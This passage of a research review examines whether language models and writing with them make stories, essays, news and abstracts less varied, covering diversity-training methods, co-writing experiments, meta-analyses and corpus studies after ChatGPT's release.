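| Without reasoning: MoDA | 0.470 | 5.47 |
| With reasoning: starting model | 0.258 | 4.90 |
| With reasoning: DivPO | 0.327 | 5.06 |
| With reasoning: MoDA | 0.800 | 3.39 |

When the model answered directly, all three methods improved both variety and quality. When it reasoned before answering, MoDA tripled the distance between answers but lowered their quality well below the starting model's. MoDA also reduced quality on this benchmark for GLM-4-9B, but raised it for Llama-3.1-8B.

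Embedding distance favours MoDA because the training rewards it directly. On a separate measure, which estimates whether one answer logically implies another, the score for the model without reasoning rose only from 0.493 to 0.537. The paper also reports large gains in variety on requests from the Artificial Hivemind study, but the quality figures reported with them are accuracy scores on general tests, such as school mathematics, and don't measure the quality of the answers to those requests.

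One published example shows how more varied answers can fit the request less well. When asked for a well-received book that often appears in lists of top books, the starting model named *To Kill a Mockingbird* six times. MoDA's six roles named six different books, including *The Great Gatsby* and *The Night Fire*, a crime novel that fits the request less well. Four of the six titles contained the word "night", so the roles had not become entirely independent.

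### Changing the training examples

If narrow examples cause much of the loss of variety, more varied examples should help. In *PRISM*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) collected stories by several teacher models for each prompt, grouped them by embedding, and chose a training set that covered as many groups as possible. They also added random noise to the trained model's internal representation of certain tokens in the prompt. During training, the model could learn to associate different noise with different stories. When it later writes, fresh noise steers it towards a different story each time.

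The researchers tested the method on 100 prompts from a Reddit forum, with 30 stories per prompt. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o scored quality from 0 to 100. The researchers measured variety as the average embedding distance, expressed as a percentage. These results are for Qwen2.5-7B.

| Method | Variety | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 30.2 | 36.1 |
| Verbalized sampling | 42.1 | 42.3 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 30.9 | 43.7 |
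| Varied examples without noise | 40.1 | 41.8 |
| Varied examples with noise (PRISM) | 41.4 | 51.0 |

The choice of examples accounts for most of PRISM's added variety. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, varied examples raised variety by 9 points and lowered quality by 2. Adding the noise then raised quality by 9 points but variety only slightly. The quality gain is harder to explain. Perhaps the noise helps the model follow one of the stories it has learned for a prompt instead of blending them. The pattern for variety was similar in an 8-billion-parameter Llama.

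Verbalized sampling also did well in this test, raising variety by 12 points and quality by 6 compared with no intervention, even though the model was small. On a second task, continuing the opening of a book, it raised variety from 18.5 to 31.9 but quality only from 32.2 to 33.4.

Springer and colleagues propose a more radical change that begins in pretraining. They split documents into short passages and put tags before each one to describe its topic, setting, characters and other features. The model learns to predict both the tags and the text. During supervised fine-tuning, it is given tags for every example answer but learns to predict only the answer. When asked for a story, the model first generates tags, such as a location in Baghdad, and then writes a story to match them.

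This separates two parts of the model's behaviour:

P(story | request) = Σ P(tags | request) × P(story | request, tags)

The sum runs over all possible sets of tags. Ordinary fine-tuning can change both factors, so a model fine-tuned on examples about a few topics will write about those topics. Annotation-based training is meant to change only the second factor, which determines how well the model writes a story on a given subject.

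Springer and colleagues trained models of up to 2.5 billion parameters in this way. On stories that began "Once upon a time", the average entropy of the eight labels was 8.56 for the largest ordinary base model, 6.88 after ordinary fine-tuning and 8.30 after annotation-based training. Annotation-based training closed about 85% of the gap between the base model and ordinary fine-tuning. Accuracy on general knowledge and reasoning tests stayed about the same. When the model skipped the tags, entropy fell to 7.01.

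The labels favour this method somewhat, because they measure features such as location that the tags vary directly. With a Qwen model judging quality, the method produced more variety than ordinary fine-tuning at a given level of quality. But the models tested were small, and their samples are weak. One story opens with soaring crime "followed by a sudden, alarming decline in the medical field". The method also requires pretraining with tags. Adding them only during fine-tuning left variety close to the level of ordinary fine-tuning, so developers can't simply apply the method to an existing model. The experiments stopped before preference training, which could narrow the choice of tags again if some kinds of story earned higher rewards.

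Other methods give a model more creative writing to draw on. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) proposes further pretraining on creative writing before reinforcement learning, because a reward can only reinforce what the model can already write. *CreativeInstruct* (Sahu, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin, 2026) trained models to insert markers around passages where they should write more freely, like a base model.

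### What readers notice

Zhang and colleagues compared direct requests, requests for a list, and verbalized sampling. For each task, 30 people rated how different pairs of outputs were, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| Task | Direct request | List | Verbalized sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

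For jokes, asking for a list produced nearly all of the improvement. For stories, the list made almost no difference, while verbalized sampling added about 0.3 points. The story result is the best evidence against Liu and colleagues' conclusion that a plain list works as well as verbalized sampling, which they based on short answers and automatic scores. The instruction to sample at random, or the probabilities themselves, may matter more when each answer is a story. But the improvement was modest, and the raters judged only variety while Claude judged quality, so the ratings don't show whether readers would have found the more varied stories equally good.

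In the *CreativeInstruct* study, human annotators rated the new model's stories as more creative than those of the ordinary post-trained model in 70.3% of cases. Higher creativity ratings don't establish greater variety, since a model could write much the same striking story every time. Sahu and colleagues also report greater variety without a loss of quality.

For MoDA, PRISM and annotation-based training, the main evidence on both variety and quality comes from automatic measures and model judges. Schaeffer and colleagues' rewordings show why this is a problem, since embeddings can spread out a great deal while the number of ideas hardly changes. Springer and colleagues' labels, such as location and genre, are closer to what a reader would notice. But a reader may still find two stories with the same plot repetitive, even if one is set in Baghdad and the other in a lighthouse.

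Human raters noticed more variety in stories produced with verbalized sampling, and model judges in two studies found either a modest loss of quality or a gain. In everyday use, the effect on variety depends on how one of the five stories is chosen. A provider could show each user one at random, which would spread the variety across users. If users choose for themselves and usually pick the most familiar story, much of the variety will disappear.

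## Do people who write with AI produce more similar work?

In most experiments they do, though the effect is usually modest. Researchers typically assign people at random to write with or without a model, then compare how similar the texts are within each group. The main experiments used models from GPT-3 to GPT-5.2, and newer models have since replaced all of them.

This question predates chatbots. Anderson, Shah and Kreminski (2024), in *Homogenization Effects of Large Language Models*, cite a 2020 study by Arnold and colleagues in which single-word suggestions on phone keyboards made people's writing more predictable. Chatbots can suggest much more than single words, including whole plots.

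### Better stories that are more alike

Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, asked 293 people in the UK to write an eight-sentence adventure story for teenagers and young adults. Each writer got one of three settings at random: the open seas, a jungle or another planet. One group wrote alone. A second group could ask GPT-4 for one story idea in the form of a three-sentence plot summary, and a third could ask for up to five. Writers could not paste the ideas into their stories or change the prompt. Of those who had the option, 88% asked for at least one idea.

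Another 600 people rated the stories on nine-point scales before learning which writers had used AI. The novelty score averaged ratings of how novel, original and rare a story was. The usefulness score covered whether the story suited its audience, could grow into a book and might interest a publisher. Access to one AI idea raised novelty by 5.4% and usefulness by 3.7%. Access to five raised novelty by 8.1% (0.31 points) and usefulness by 9.0% (0.45 points).

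Most of the benefit went to less creative writers. Before the task, everyone took a short test in which they listed ten words as different from one another as possible. Among low scorers, access to five ideas raised novelty by 10.7% and usefulness by 11.5%. High scorers wrote well-rated stories with or without the ideas.

To measure similarity, Doshi and Hauser calculated an embedding for each story and took its cosine similarity to the average embedding of the other stories in its group, multiplied by 100. Stories more typical of their group therefore score higher. The scale runs from 0 to 100, but the scores of people who wrote alone spanned only 8.1 points. Access to one idea raised the average score by 0.87 points, and access to five raised it by 0.72. Doshi and Hauser express these increases as 10.7% and 8.9% of the 8.1-point range.

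A standard deviation would measure the spread better than the range, which depends only on the two most extreme stories and tends to widen as a group grows. If the scores of the 95 people who wrote alone follow a bell curve, a range of 8.1 implies a standard deviation of about 1.6. If so, access to AI ideas moved the average story about half a standard deviation towards the centre. A shift that size would be hard to notice in any two stories, but it could matter across thousands.

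The stories also stayed close to the plots that GPT-4 supplied. Doshi and Hauser compared each story with the first idea its writer had received, or with a random idea on the same topic if the writer had received none. The average similarity was 82.9 for people who wrote alone and about 4 points higher in both AI groups. Having a choice of ideas hardly reduced the similarity, perhaps because GPT-4's ideas resembled one another.

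### Individual gain, collective loss

Doshi and Hauser compare their result to a social dilemma, in which each person gains from a choice that leaves everyone worse off if all make it. A writer who asks AI for ideas gets better ratings. If every writer does the same, stories become more alike, but no single writer has a reason to stop.

*Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (Mikeda, 2026) develops the argument by treating variety as a public good to which each distinctive work contributes. Mikeda argues that people who write with AI get plenty of practice at steering a model and polishing its output, but little at judging originality. The paper offers no new data, but it fits Doshi and Hauser's finding that writers with access to AI ideas rated their own stories no differently from writers without it.

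The experiment shows that AI ideas improved individual stories and made them slightly more similar to one another, but it doesn't establish that readers end up worse off. They might prefer a slightly less varied collection of better stories. Doshi and Hauser never asked anyone to judge a whole collection, and each rater read only six stories, two per setting, which left little chance to notice repetition. A reader who had already met the same sea monster in many stories might give the next one a low score for novelty. The individual gain could therefore shrink as more writers used the same model, and some might then go back to their own ideas. The AI ideas did little for the ratings of the most creative writers, so in these data those writers don't have to choose between better ratings and more varied stories.

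### The link to feedback tuning

Most experiments compare writing with one model to writing without a model, so they can't show whether the model's training matters. *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (Padmakumar and He, 2023) tested two models. The study hired 38 freelancers with experience in writing or copyediting, who produced 300 argumentative essays on ten topics, such as the most important things students learn at school. In each session, a writer completed one essay alone, one with davinci, a base version of GPT-3, and one with text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had tuned with human feedback. When a writer pressed the tab key, five continuations appeared, and the writer could accept one, edit it or reject them all. Writers had to ask for suggestions at least five times per essay.

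Padmakumar and He used GPT-3.5 to summarize each essay as a list of key points. They measured the overlap between lists with Rouge-L, a score based on the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order. They also grouped similar key points and counted how many distinct ones remained. They tried four thresholds for deciding when two points count as the same. The table uses one of these, but the tuned model had the lowest figure at all four.

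| | Alone | Base model | Feedback-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the text from the model | – | 36% | 32% |
| Average overlap between key points | 0.154 | 0.158 | 0.166 |
| Distinct key points | 94.1% | 92.7% | 87.7% |
| Distinct five-word sequences | 99.1% | 98.8% | 97.7% |

Writers accepted about 70% of the suggestions from either model, but only the tuned model made their essays significantly more alike. Key points in those essays overlapped 8% more than in essays written alone. Repeated five-word sequences more than doubled but remained rare. The extra similarity came mainly from text the model supplied, while the passages people wrote themselves stayed as varied as before.

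This is the most direct evidence that tuning a model on feedback can make human writing more alike. The same pool of writers used both models through the same interface, and the models contributed similar amounts of text. If help from a machine alone were the cause, the base model should have had a similar effect.

However, the comparison doesn't isolate preference training. Padmakumar and He class text-davinci-003 as an InstructGPT model, and the InstructGPT recipe begins with supervised fine-tuning, the stage at which OLMo 3's stories lost most of their variety. The two models' pretraining may also have differed, since OpenAI released davinci in 2020 and text-davinci-003 in late 2022. To separate these causes, researchers would need another group of writers using a model with the same pretraining and supervised fine-tuning as text-davinci-003 but no preference training.

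The main significance test probably makes the result look more certain than it is, because it treats the essays' scores as independent. Each score is an essay's average similarity to the other essays on its topic, so one unusual essay changes the scores of all the others. Many writers also contributed several essays. However, a permutation test on the distinct key points also found a significant difference.

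### Converging on what?

A rise in average similarity doesn't show what the texts are becoming similar to. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) tested whether writing with AI converges on a particular style. They asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write in English about a favourite food, celebrity and festival, and to write an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. About half, chosen at random, received suggestions from GPT-4o in the text box whenever they paused for a tenth of a second.

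With these suggestions, Indian participants wrote more like Americans. They chose different subjects and began to describe Indian food and festivals as a Western outsider might. The paper illustrates the problem with a cartoon in which someone means to name the Bollywood actor Shah Rukh Khan, sees the suggestion "Sylvester Stallone" and accepts it. The suggestions also saved Americans more effort than they saved Indians. This convergence between groups is different from the homogenization Doshi and Hauser measured, because two groups' writing can become more similar even if the writing within each group stays as varied as before.

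Writers who use AI may also converge on the same opinion, or on taking no position. For *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 Americans to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 55 to a group that could use GPT-4o mini however they liked, and 45 to a group with no model. They classed 27 of the 55 as heavy users. The other 28 had generated less than 40% of their text with the model, and many had used it only to look things up or get advice.

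GPT-4o labeled each essay as for, against or neutral. The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher, in relative terms, among heavy users than among people without a model. Heavy users' essays also formed a tight cluster on a map of embeddings, apart from the human ones, while light users' essays were spread out much like those of people who wrote alone. Heavy users felt their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, but they were about as satisfied with them as other participants were with theirs.

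The heavy users chose how much to rely on the model, so the 68.9% doesn't come from a randomized comparison. People without a firm view about money may be more willing to let a model write for them, and more likely to write a neutral essay even without one. Comparing everyone who had access to the model with everyone who didn't would avoid this problem. The effect would probably be smaller, since half the people with access made little use of it.

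In Abdulhai and colleagues' second study, the writers had no say in how AI was used. The study used 86 student essays about self-driving cars from 2021, each with an expert's feedback and the student's own revision. GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a Claude Haiku model revised the same first drafts using the same feedback. The students had made small changes that moved their essays in different directions on a map of embeddings. The models made larger changes that moved the essays in a common direction, even when instructed to correct only the grammar. One student had written that the advantages of self-driving cars did not outweigh the drawbacks, so America was perhaps not ready for them. Claude's grammar correction reversed the comparison, saying that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, but kept the conclusion that America was not ready.

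The wording of the prompt can change the result. In *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?*, Inoshita, Omura and colleagues (2026) had an OpenAI model rewrite 1,375 student essays with three different prompts. Variation in how the essays connected their parts fell by 70–78%, but variation in the number of perspectives they considered rose. Depth of argument could become more or less varied, depending on how specific the prompt was. The original writers could not reject changes in either of these rewriting studies, so the results apply to people who accept every change.

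### The average effect

*Does generative AI make us think alike?* (de Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) is a meta-analysis of 61 effect sizes from 19 studies that compared people who used generative AI with people who did not. The conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), reports an average effect of d = 0.334, so AI use increased similarity by about a third of a standard deviation. If similarity scores follow bell curves, a text written with AI would be closer to the rest of its group than an unaided text is to its own group about 59% of the time. With no effect, the figure would be 50%. The result held in several sensitivity analyses, and publication bias did not explain it.

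An average like this depends heavily on which studies go into it. An earlier meta-analysis, *Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025), estimated the loss of diversity at about 0.86 standard deviations, more than twice the later estimate. It used less data, mostly from GPT-4 and text tasks. The gap between the two estimates is a reason not to treat either as a fixed property of AI assistance.

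The type of task accounts for some of the variation. *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* (Dolan, 2026) reports that de Rooij and Biskjaer sorted the studies into four categories. The effect was strongest for idea generation, in which people solve a defined problem such as how to improve public transport, and weaker for divergent thinking, in which they might list unusual uses for a paperclip. There was no strong evidence that divergent thinking, writing and visual art differed from one another. AI may still affect writing, since a real difference is easy to miss in a category with only a few studies.

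A plausible reason for the pattern is that a defined problem has fewer good answers, so people are more likely to adopt the one the model suggests. Anderson and colleagues found that people who brainstormed with ChatGPT each came up with more ideas, but that different users' ideas were more alike. They traced this to ChatGPT making similar suggestions to different people. They also argue that people could resist the effect if they knew what the model tends to suggest.

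Dolan also reports a comparison between people and chatbots, which the *Artificial Hivemind* study lacked. Wenger and Kenett gave the same verbal creativity tests to 102 people and 22 chatbots. The chatbots scored about as well as the average person or slightly better, but their answers were significantly more alike than the people's. The tests asked for short answers, not stories, but the results suggest that if the 102 people relied on the 22 chatbots for ideas, they would have a narrower range to draw on than they have on their own.

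Two further results from the meta-analysis each rest on only a few studies. In some experiments, people's ideas remained more alike on new tasks after they stopped using AI. Variety also declined slightly outside the laboratory. Research in that setting includes *The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening*, in which Moon, Kushlev and colleagues look for changes in hundreds of thousands of college application essays.

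### When the effect shrinks

Writers in many of these experiments had little reason to be original and few ways to steer the model. Jo and Raghavan (2026) changed both in *Incentives shape how humans co-create with generative AI*. They asked 200 people to write a story of 250 to 350 words. Everyone had up to five minutes to plan without AI. Half then had to use GPT-5 mini at least once while writing, but could otherwise use it as they wished. The researchers told half of each group that they were in a competition with thousands of entries, and that the most original quarter would earn bonuses of $2 to $7. They asked the others to imagine they were in a writing class, where an A would earn $2.50 and a B $1.

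Of the people who had access to the model, 91% asked it for a full draft. These drafts were very similar to one another, and many began with the narrator waking up somewhere. But people rarely submitted them unchanged. In the group rewarded for originality, the average cosine similarity was 0.39 between the first AI drafts and 0.26 between the final stories. Stories by people who wrote alone for the same reward averaged 0.22. Editing and further requests to the model removed about three-quarters of the gap between the AI drafts and the stories written alone.

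The remaining similarity was in content and style. Measures based on shared wording found almost no difference between the final stories and those written without AI, but most embedding measures still found one. People seem to have changed the phrasing of the drafts more than the underlying stories.

Among people who wrote with the model, those rewarded for originality produced more varied stories than those rewarded for grades, but the reward made no clear difference among people writing alone. Money may not explain the whole effect, because the originality group was also explicitly told to stand out. Those in the originality group who had the model got the extra variety by using less of its text. They also spent up to 50% more time writing prompts than the other group, but the extra prompting did not seem to make their stories more varied.

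Jo and Raghavan measured how much of the model's text people had kept by calculating the share of ten-word sequences in each story that came from the model. Stories with a low share were almost as varied as those by people who wrote alone, while stories with a high share were much more alike. People chose how much to rely on the model, as Abdulhai and colleagues' heavy users did, so other differences between them may partly explain the result. Those who relied on the model most also had more experience with AI, so experience does not seem to lead people to avoid the patterns typical of AI writing.

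Another option is to change the assistant. In *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance*, Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues (2026) had 247 people write an argumentative essay and a creative one, with five minutes for each. Some wrote alone, some had one assistant (either GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.6), and others had both models at once in different roles. For creative essays, one model commented on imagination and voice and the other on structure. The assistants gave feedback of up to 50 words at a time.

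The researchers used a language model to extract key points from the essays, then measured how similar these points were across writers. The average similarity was 0.735 for people who wrote alone, 0.748 with one assistant and 0.737 with two. Essay quality, as rated by GPT-5.2 on a five-point scale, improved by 0.33 points with one assistant and 0.23 with two. People with two assistants more often felt overwhelmed or confused.

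The case for two assistants is weaker than these averages suggest. Essays written with one assistant were significantly more alike than essays written with none (p = 0.033), but the difference between one assistant and two was not significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.065). The experiment also changed both the number of models and their roles, so either could explain the difference. In the single-assistant group, some people used GPT and others used Claude. If they had all used the same model, their essays might have been even more alike.

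The stage at which a person contributes may matter more than the number of assistants. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, passed stories along a chain of contributors. One planned the story and the next wrote it, then two rounds of review and revision followed. The 153 chains produced 427 stories, counting each draft and revision separately. Human judges rated stories from all-AI chains as more creative than those from all-human chains, but the all-AI stories were less varied.

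Li and colleagues then had a person do one stage of a writing chain and AI do the rest. A human planner increased variety without lowering creativity, and the added variety survived the later AI stages. Human revisers also increased variety, but their stories were rated less creative. A human writer or reviewer in the middle made much less difference. These results may be because people often removed or transformed parts of a story, while AI tended to keep what was there and elaborate on it, which would preserve an unusual plan as readily as a common one.

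This helps explain Doshi and Hauser's result. In their experiment, GPT-4 planned and a person wrote, which is close to one of the arrangements that added little variety in Li and colleagues' chains. But each arrangement had only 21 to 24 complete chains. Planning without AI also isn't always enough to keep stories varied, since Jo and Raghavan's writers did this and still produced more similar stories when they had the model. Perhaps some asked for a draft without telling the model much about their plan.

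### When AI ideas add variety

In one large experiment, people's ideas became more diverse as a group, rather than more similar, when they saw AI ideas mixed in with human ones. Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2024), in *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas*, showed people example ideas and asked them to think of new uses for an object. Including AI ideas among the examples didn't change the average creativity of people's ideas.

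The comparison group probably explains much of the difference. People in Doshi and Hauser's solo condition saw no examples. Psychologists have long known that seeing examples can constrain people's later ideas, whoever came up with the examples. Everyone in Ashkinaze and colleagues' experiment saw examples, so the experiment tested whether AI ideas narrowed people's thinking more than other people's ideas would have. The AI ideas may have made the examples more varied. To make the two experiments more comparable, Doshi and Hauser could have added a group in which each writer received a plot summary from a different person.

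The experiments also differ in how much of the work people could hand over to AI. Participants in Ashkinaze and colleagues' experiment saw AI ideas in passing and could not ask a model to do the task. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) describes an experiment by Chen and Chan on advertising copy, in which the similarity of the advertisements rose by 60% when people used AI as a ghostwriter and by 32% when they used it to review their work. The task mattered too, since thinking of new uses for an object is divergent thinking, for which the meta-analysis found weaker effects than for idea generation.

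Whether AI increases or reduces variety could depend on the share of people who use it. Most of these experiments measure similarity among people who all had the same kind of help, as if everyone used AI. But Abdulhai and colleagues and Jo and Raghavan both found that text written largely by a model forms its own cluster, away from human writing, so adding some of it to a human collection could increase the collection's variety.

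Suppose the average distance between two unaided stories is 0.7, between two AI-assisted stories 0.6, and between one of each 0.8. If half the writers use AI, a quarter of all pairs are unaided, a quarter are assisted and half are mixed. The average distance is then

0.25 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.725

In this example, variety rises from 0.7 to 0.725 when half the writers use AI, then falls to 0.6 when everyone does. Researchers could test this by combining unaided and assisted stories in different proportions and measuring the variety of each mixture. Doshi and Hauser's 293 stories would be enough for a first attempt.

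## Has published and personal writing become more alike since ChatGPT?

In some respects it has. Since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, stories on Reddit and abstracts of computer science papers have become more uniform in complexity, and US college applicants' essays have become more alike in their ideas. Online news shows no clear loss of vocabulary. These findings come from comparing writing across years in which much else changed, so they are weaker evidence about causes than the co-writing experiments, which randomly assigned people to write with or without AI.

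### Stories, local news and abstracts

*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 880,000 texts from seven datasets. The study appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026. Only three of the datasets show change over time: 318,490 stories from a Reddit forum for writing prompts, 379,583 local news articles from the website Patch, and 80,238 abstracts of computer science papers. All three begin in January 2018. The news articles end in November 2023, and the other two datasets end a year later.

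The researchers scored every text on five measures of complexity, including the share of distinct words and the average distance between grammatically linked words. They then calculated how much the scores varied among texts from the same month. A fall in this variance means that texts have become more alike in complexity, though not necessarily in other ways. A lighthouse story could match a war story on these measures and differ widely from another lighthouse story.

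The statistical model allowed for an existing trend, a sudden change when ChatGPT appeared, and a change in the trend afterwards.

| Texts | Trend in variance before ChatGPT | Sudden change at release | Change in trend afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit stories | No clear trend | No clear change | Downward |
| Patch news | Slightly upward | Sharp drop | Downward, barely significant |
| Abstracts | Downward | No clear change | Downward, nearly tripling the rate of decline |

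The sudden drop in news is hard to attribute to ChatGPT, because few local reporters would have changed how they wrote within weeks. A change in who wrote for the site could also have caused it. The gradual declines in stories and abstracts fit the spread of a new tool better, although abstracts were already becoming more uniform before ChatGPT.

Sourati and colleagues also used a program called Binoculars to estimate the share of AI-written texts each month, then tested whether that share helped predict later variance. The share did for stories and abstracts but not for news, the only collection with a sudden drop. The result for stories is fragile because the model used the previous 20 months of both series, so it had to estimate 41 coefficients from 62 usable months. Even a solid result wouldn't establish cause, since something else could have driven both series.

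### When a model rewrites the text

In a second experiment, Sourati and colleagues avoided confounding from other changes over time by having GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro rewrite 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 abstracts written before ChatGPT. The instructions were neutral, such as "Rephrase the following text". The researchers summarize the result as a 21–50% fall in the variance of complexity.

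The main results cover 12 combinations of model, instruction and type of text. Variance fell significantly in ten of them, by between 18% and 51%. In another, the fall was within the margin of error. In the last, where Llama improved the grammar of abstracts, variance rose by 23%.

The 21–50% range suggests how uniform the complexity of writing might become if everyone used one of these models to rewrite everything. It doesn't measure how much published writing has changed. It also comes from models that were long out of date by the time the journal published the study.

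Sourati and colleagues conclude that rewriting preserves the core meaning, because 87% of the rewritten texts had a cosine similarity above 0.95 to their originals. But Abdulhai and colleagues found that even grammar corrections moved essays in a common direction and could reverse a claim. Both findings can be true, because a similarity of 0.95 allows a small shift in each text, and small shifts in the same direction can make a collection more alike. The score may also stay high when a claim is reversed, if most of the words stay the same. Four members of Sourati's team checked the measure by rating the similarity in meaning of 20 pairs of Reddit texts, too few to show how often such reversals occur.

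Rewriting also weakened clues about who had written a text. The researchers trained classifiers on original texts to predict traits such as age, political party and personality, then ran them on the rewritten versions. On a scale from 0 to 1, the classifiers' score for age group fell from 0.351 to 0.260, close to the 0.244 expected from guessing. After GPT-3.5 rewrote speeches by members of Congress, the classifiers more often labelled the speakers as older, male and Democratic.

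That pattern suggests convergence on a particular kind of voice. However, the classifiers had learned only from original texts, so they may have done worse because the rewritten style was unfamiliar, even if the clues were still there. Training new classifiers on rewritten texts would show how much information the rewriting removed.

### College application essays

Applicants write personal statements about their own lives and want to stand out, which makes the statements a revealing test. Moon and colleagues compared statements by 372,793 applicants from before and after ChatGPT's release. *LLM-Era College Admissions Essays Exhibit Paradoxical Semantic Trends*, an earlier version of the paper, reports that they applied to four US universities.

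The later essays used more varied words, but their sentences expressed less varied ideas, and whole essays were more alike. An applicant might replace a repeated "hard" with "arduous" and "formidable" while telling the same story as thousands of others about overcoming an injury through discipline. During post-training, OLMo 3's stories also became more varied in wording and closer in meaning. With so many essays, even a tiny change would be statistically significant, so significance alone doesn't show that an admissions officer would notice the difference.

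Three controlled experiments tested whether AI could produce this pattern. An opinion piece in the Greek newspaper To Vima describes students providing essays they wrote before 2022, then using AI to revise them or generate new ones. Both methods made the words more varied and the ideas less varied, but the revised essays stayed more distinct than the new ones. According to Moon and colleagues, this happens because varied words tend to go with varied ideas in people's essays, but that link is weaker or reversed in AI writing.

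Raters judged the later essays to be more creative, even though their ideas were more alike. The higher ratings came from greater word variety, which outweighed the loss of variety in ideas. This remained true when human and AI raters considered many essays together, so the ratings weren't only due to people reading one essay at a time and not seeing how common its story was.

If people choosing between two stories respond to vocabulary as the admissions essay raters in Moon and colleagues' study did, preference training would reward varied wording and do little to discourage familiar plots. But votes on stories may follow a different pattern from ratings of essays.

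### Why news vocabulary looks unchanged

Fitterer, Gangl and Ulbrich (2025), in *Testing English News Articles for Lexical Homogenization*, compared about 33,000 online news articles from 2018 with about 29,000 from 2024. After removing common words such as "the", they had just under 9.5 million words from each year. They expected vocabulary to have become less varied but did not find that it had.

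One of their measures counts the distinct words in every 50-word stretch of an article. The average was 44 in both years. A second measure also barely changed. To judge what counted as a real change, the researchers split each year's articles in half and compared the halves, which differed about as much as the two years did. A third measure, the average number of words an article runs before repetition passes a set level, rose from 214 to 255, which points to more varied vocabulary.

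Words typical of AI writing, such as "delve", rose from 0.23% to 0.35% of the total, an increase of about half. The word list came from a study of biomedical abstracts, so it may suit news less well. The increase still suggests that AI has influenced news writing, either because journalists use it or because they have picked up its vocabulary.

This null result is compatible with the other studies because it concerns variety within each article. If every newspaper printed the same article, each copy could still average 44 distinct words out of 50. The table separates variety within articles from variety between them.

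| Study | Within each text | Between texts |
|---|---|---|
| Fitterer and colleagues, online news | Vocabulary about as varied or more so | Not measured |
| Moon and colleagues, application essays | Words more varied, ideas less so | Essays less distinct |
| Sourati and colleagues, stories, local news and abstracts | Average complexity higher | Complexity more uniform |

Texts can become more complex on average while also becoming more similar in complexity. Suppose one writer's texts have 40% distinct words and another's have 60%. If AI raises the first writer to 60% and leaves the second unchanged, the average rises from 50% to 60% and the difference between them disappears. Comparing only averages would show the richer vocabulary but miss the homogenization.

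News may also have changed less than other writing, since professional editors already enforced a house style. Comparing how different outlets covered similar events in 2018 and 2024 would test whether their articles have become more alike.

### What else could explain the changes?

Part of the change probably comes from text that models wrote outright. *Homogenizing effect of large language models (LLMs) on creative diversity* (Moon, Green and Kushlev) compared 2,200 admissions essays by people and GPT-4, and found that each additional human essay added more new ideas to the collection than each additional GPT-4 essay did. Model-written text is now common in some kinds of writing. *How heavily are PhD students offloading their scientific writing to AI?* (Gross, Shvadron and Zhang, 2026) detected AI writing in 29% of US science and engineering dissertations filed in 2026 and in none from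 before 2023. Fewer than 5% of the 2026 dissertations disclosed any AI use.

Estimates for admissions essays are lower. *The Digital Divide in Generative AI* (Lee, Borchers and colleagues, 2026) studied 81,663 applications to one selective engineering school. It estimated that models wrote about 10% of the text in 2023–24 essays by applicants with fee waivers, a sign of financial need, and 8% in essays by other applicants that season. The same method gave 3–5% for earlier seasons, when hardly anyone could have used ChatGPT, so part of the 2023–24 estimates is error.

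At that level of use, direct generation might not make a collection much more uniform. Suppose AI rewrites 10% of texts and halves the variance of complexity among them. If their average complexity stays the same, the variance of the whole collection falls by only 5%. If their average also shifts by three-quarters of a standard deviation, the gap between AI and human texts adds enough variance to cancel that fall. Sourati and colleagues could test how much generated text contributes to the trend by removing the texts their detector flagged and recalculating it. Any remaining decline could still come from partly AI-written texts that the detector missed. Document histories that distinguish typed from pasted passages would help show whether it does.

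People may also imitate AI writing without using AI themselves. Fitterer and colleagues cite research by Yakura and colleagues showing that words typical of ChatGPT became more common in speech after its release, though some of the speakers may have been reading from AI-written scripts. A cleaner test would compare essays written on similar questions before and after 2022, in supervised exams without internet access. If those essays also became more alike, the reason could not be that students used AI while writing them.

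College essays may also have changed because different students applied or because applicants chose different topics. Many colleges stopped requiring test scores during the pandemic, which may have drawn different applicants. In June 2023 the US Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions, which could have changed how applicants wrote about their backgrounds. The next application season was also the first in which most applicants had easy access to ChatGPT, so timing alone can't separate the ruling's effects from ChatGPT's. Moon and colleagues found that the changes were strongest among minority applicants, which could reflect greater use of AI or a stronger response to the ruling.

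The controlled experiments show that AI can produce the pattern in the essays, but they don't show how much of the change between years AI caused. Researchers could compare essays that answer the same question, from applicants with similar backgrounds, at universities that changed their admissions policies at different times. For Reddit stories and scientific abstracts, they could follow the same authors from before 2022 to after it, which would rule out a change in who was writing as the explanation.

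Some of the convergence, including in the abstracts, began before ChatGPT. Lee and colleagues found that essays by richer and poorer applicants were already becoming more alike in word length and complexity, though the change sped up afterwards. But *Impersonal Statements*, a report on an earlier stage of the admissions research with more than 160,000 essays, says that checks ruled out earlier trends and effects of the pandemic as explanations. The news study can't test for earlier trends because it has only one year of data from before ChatGPT and one from after.

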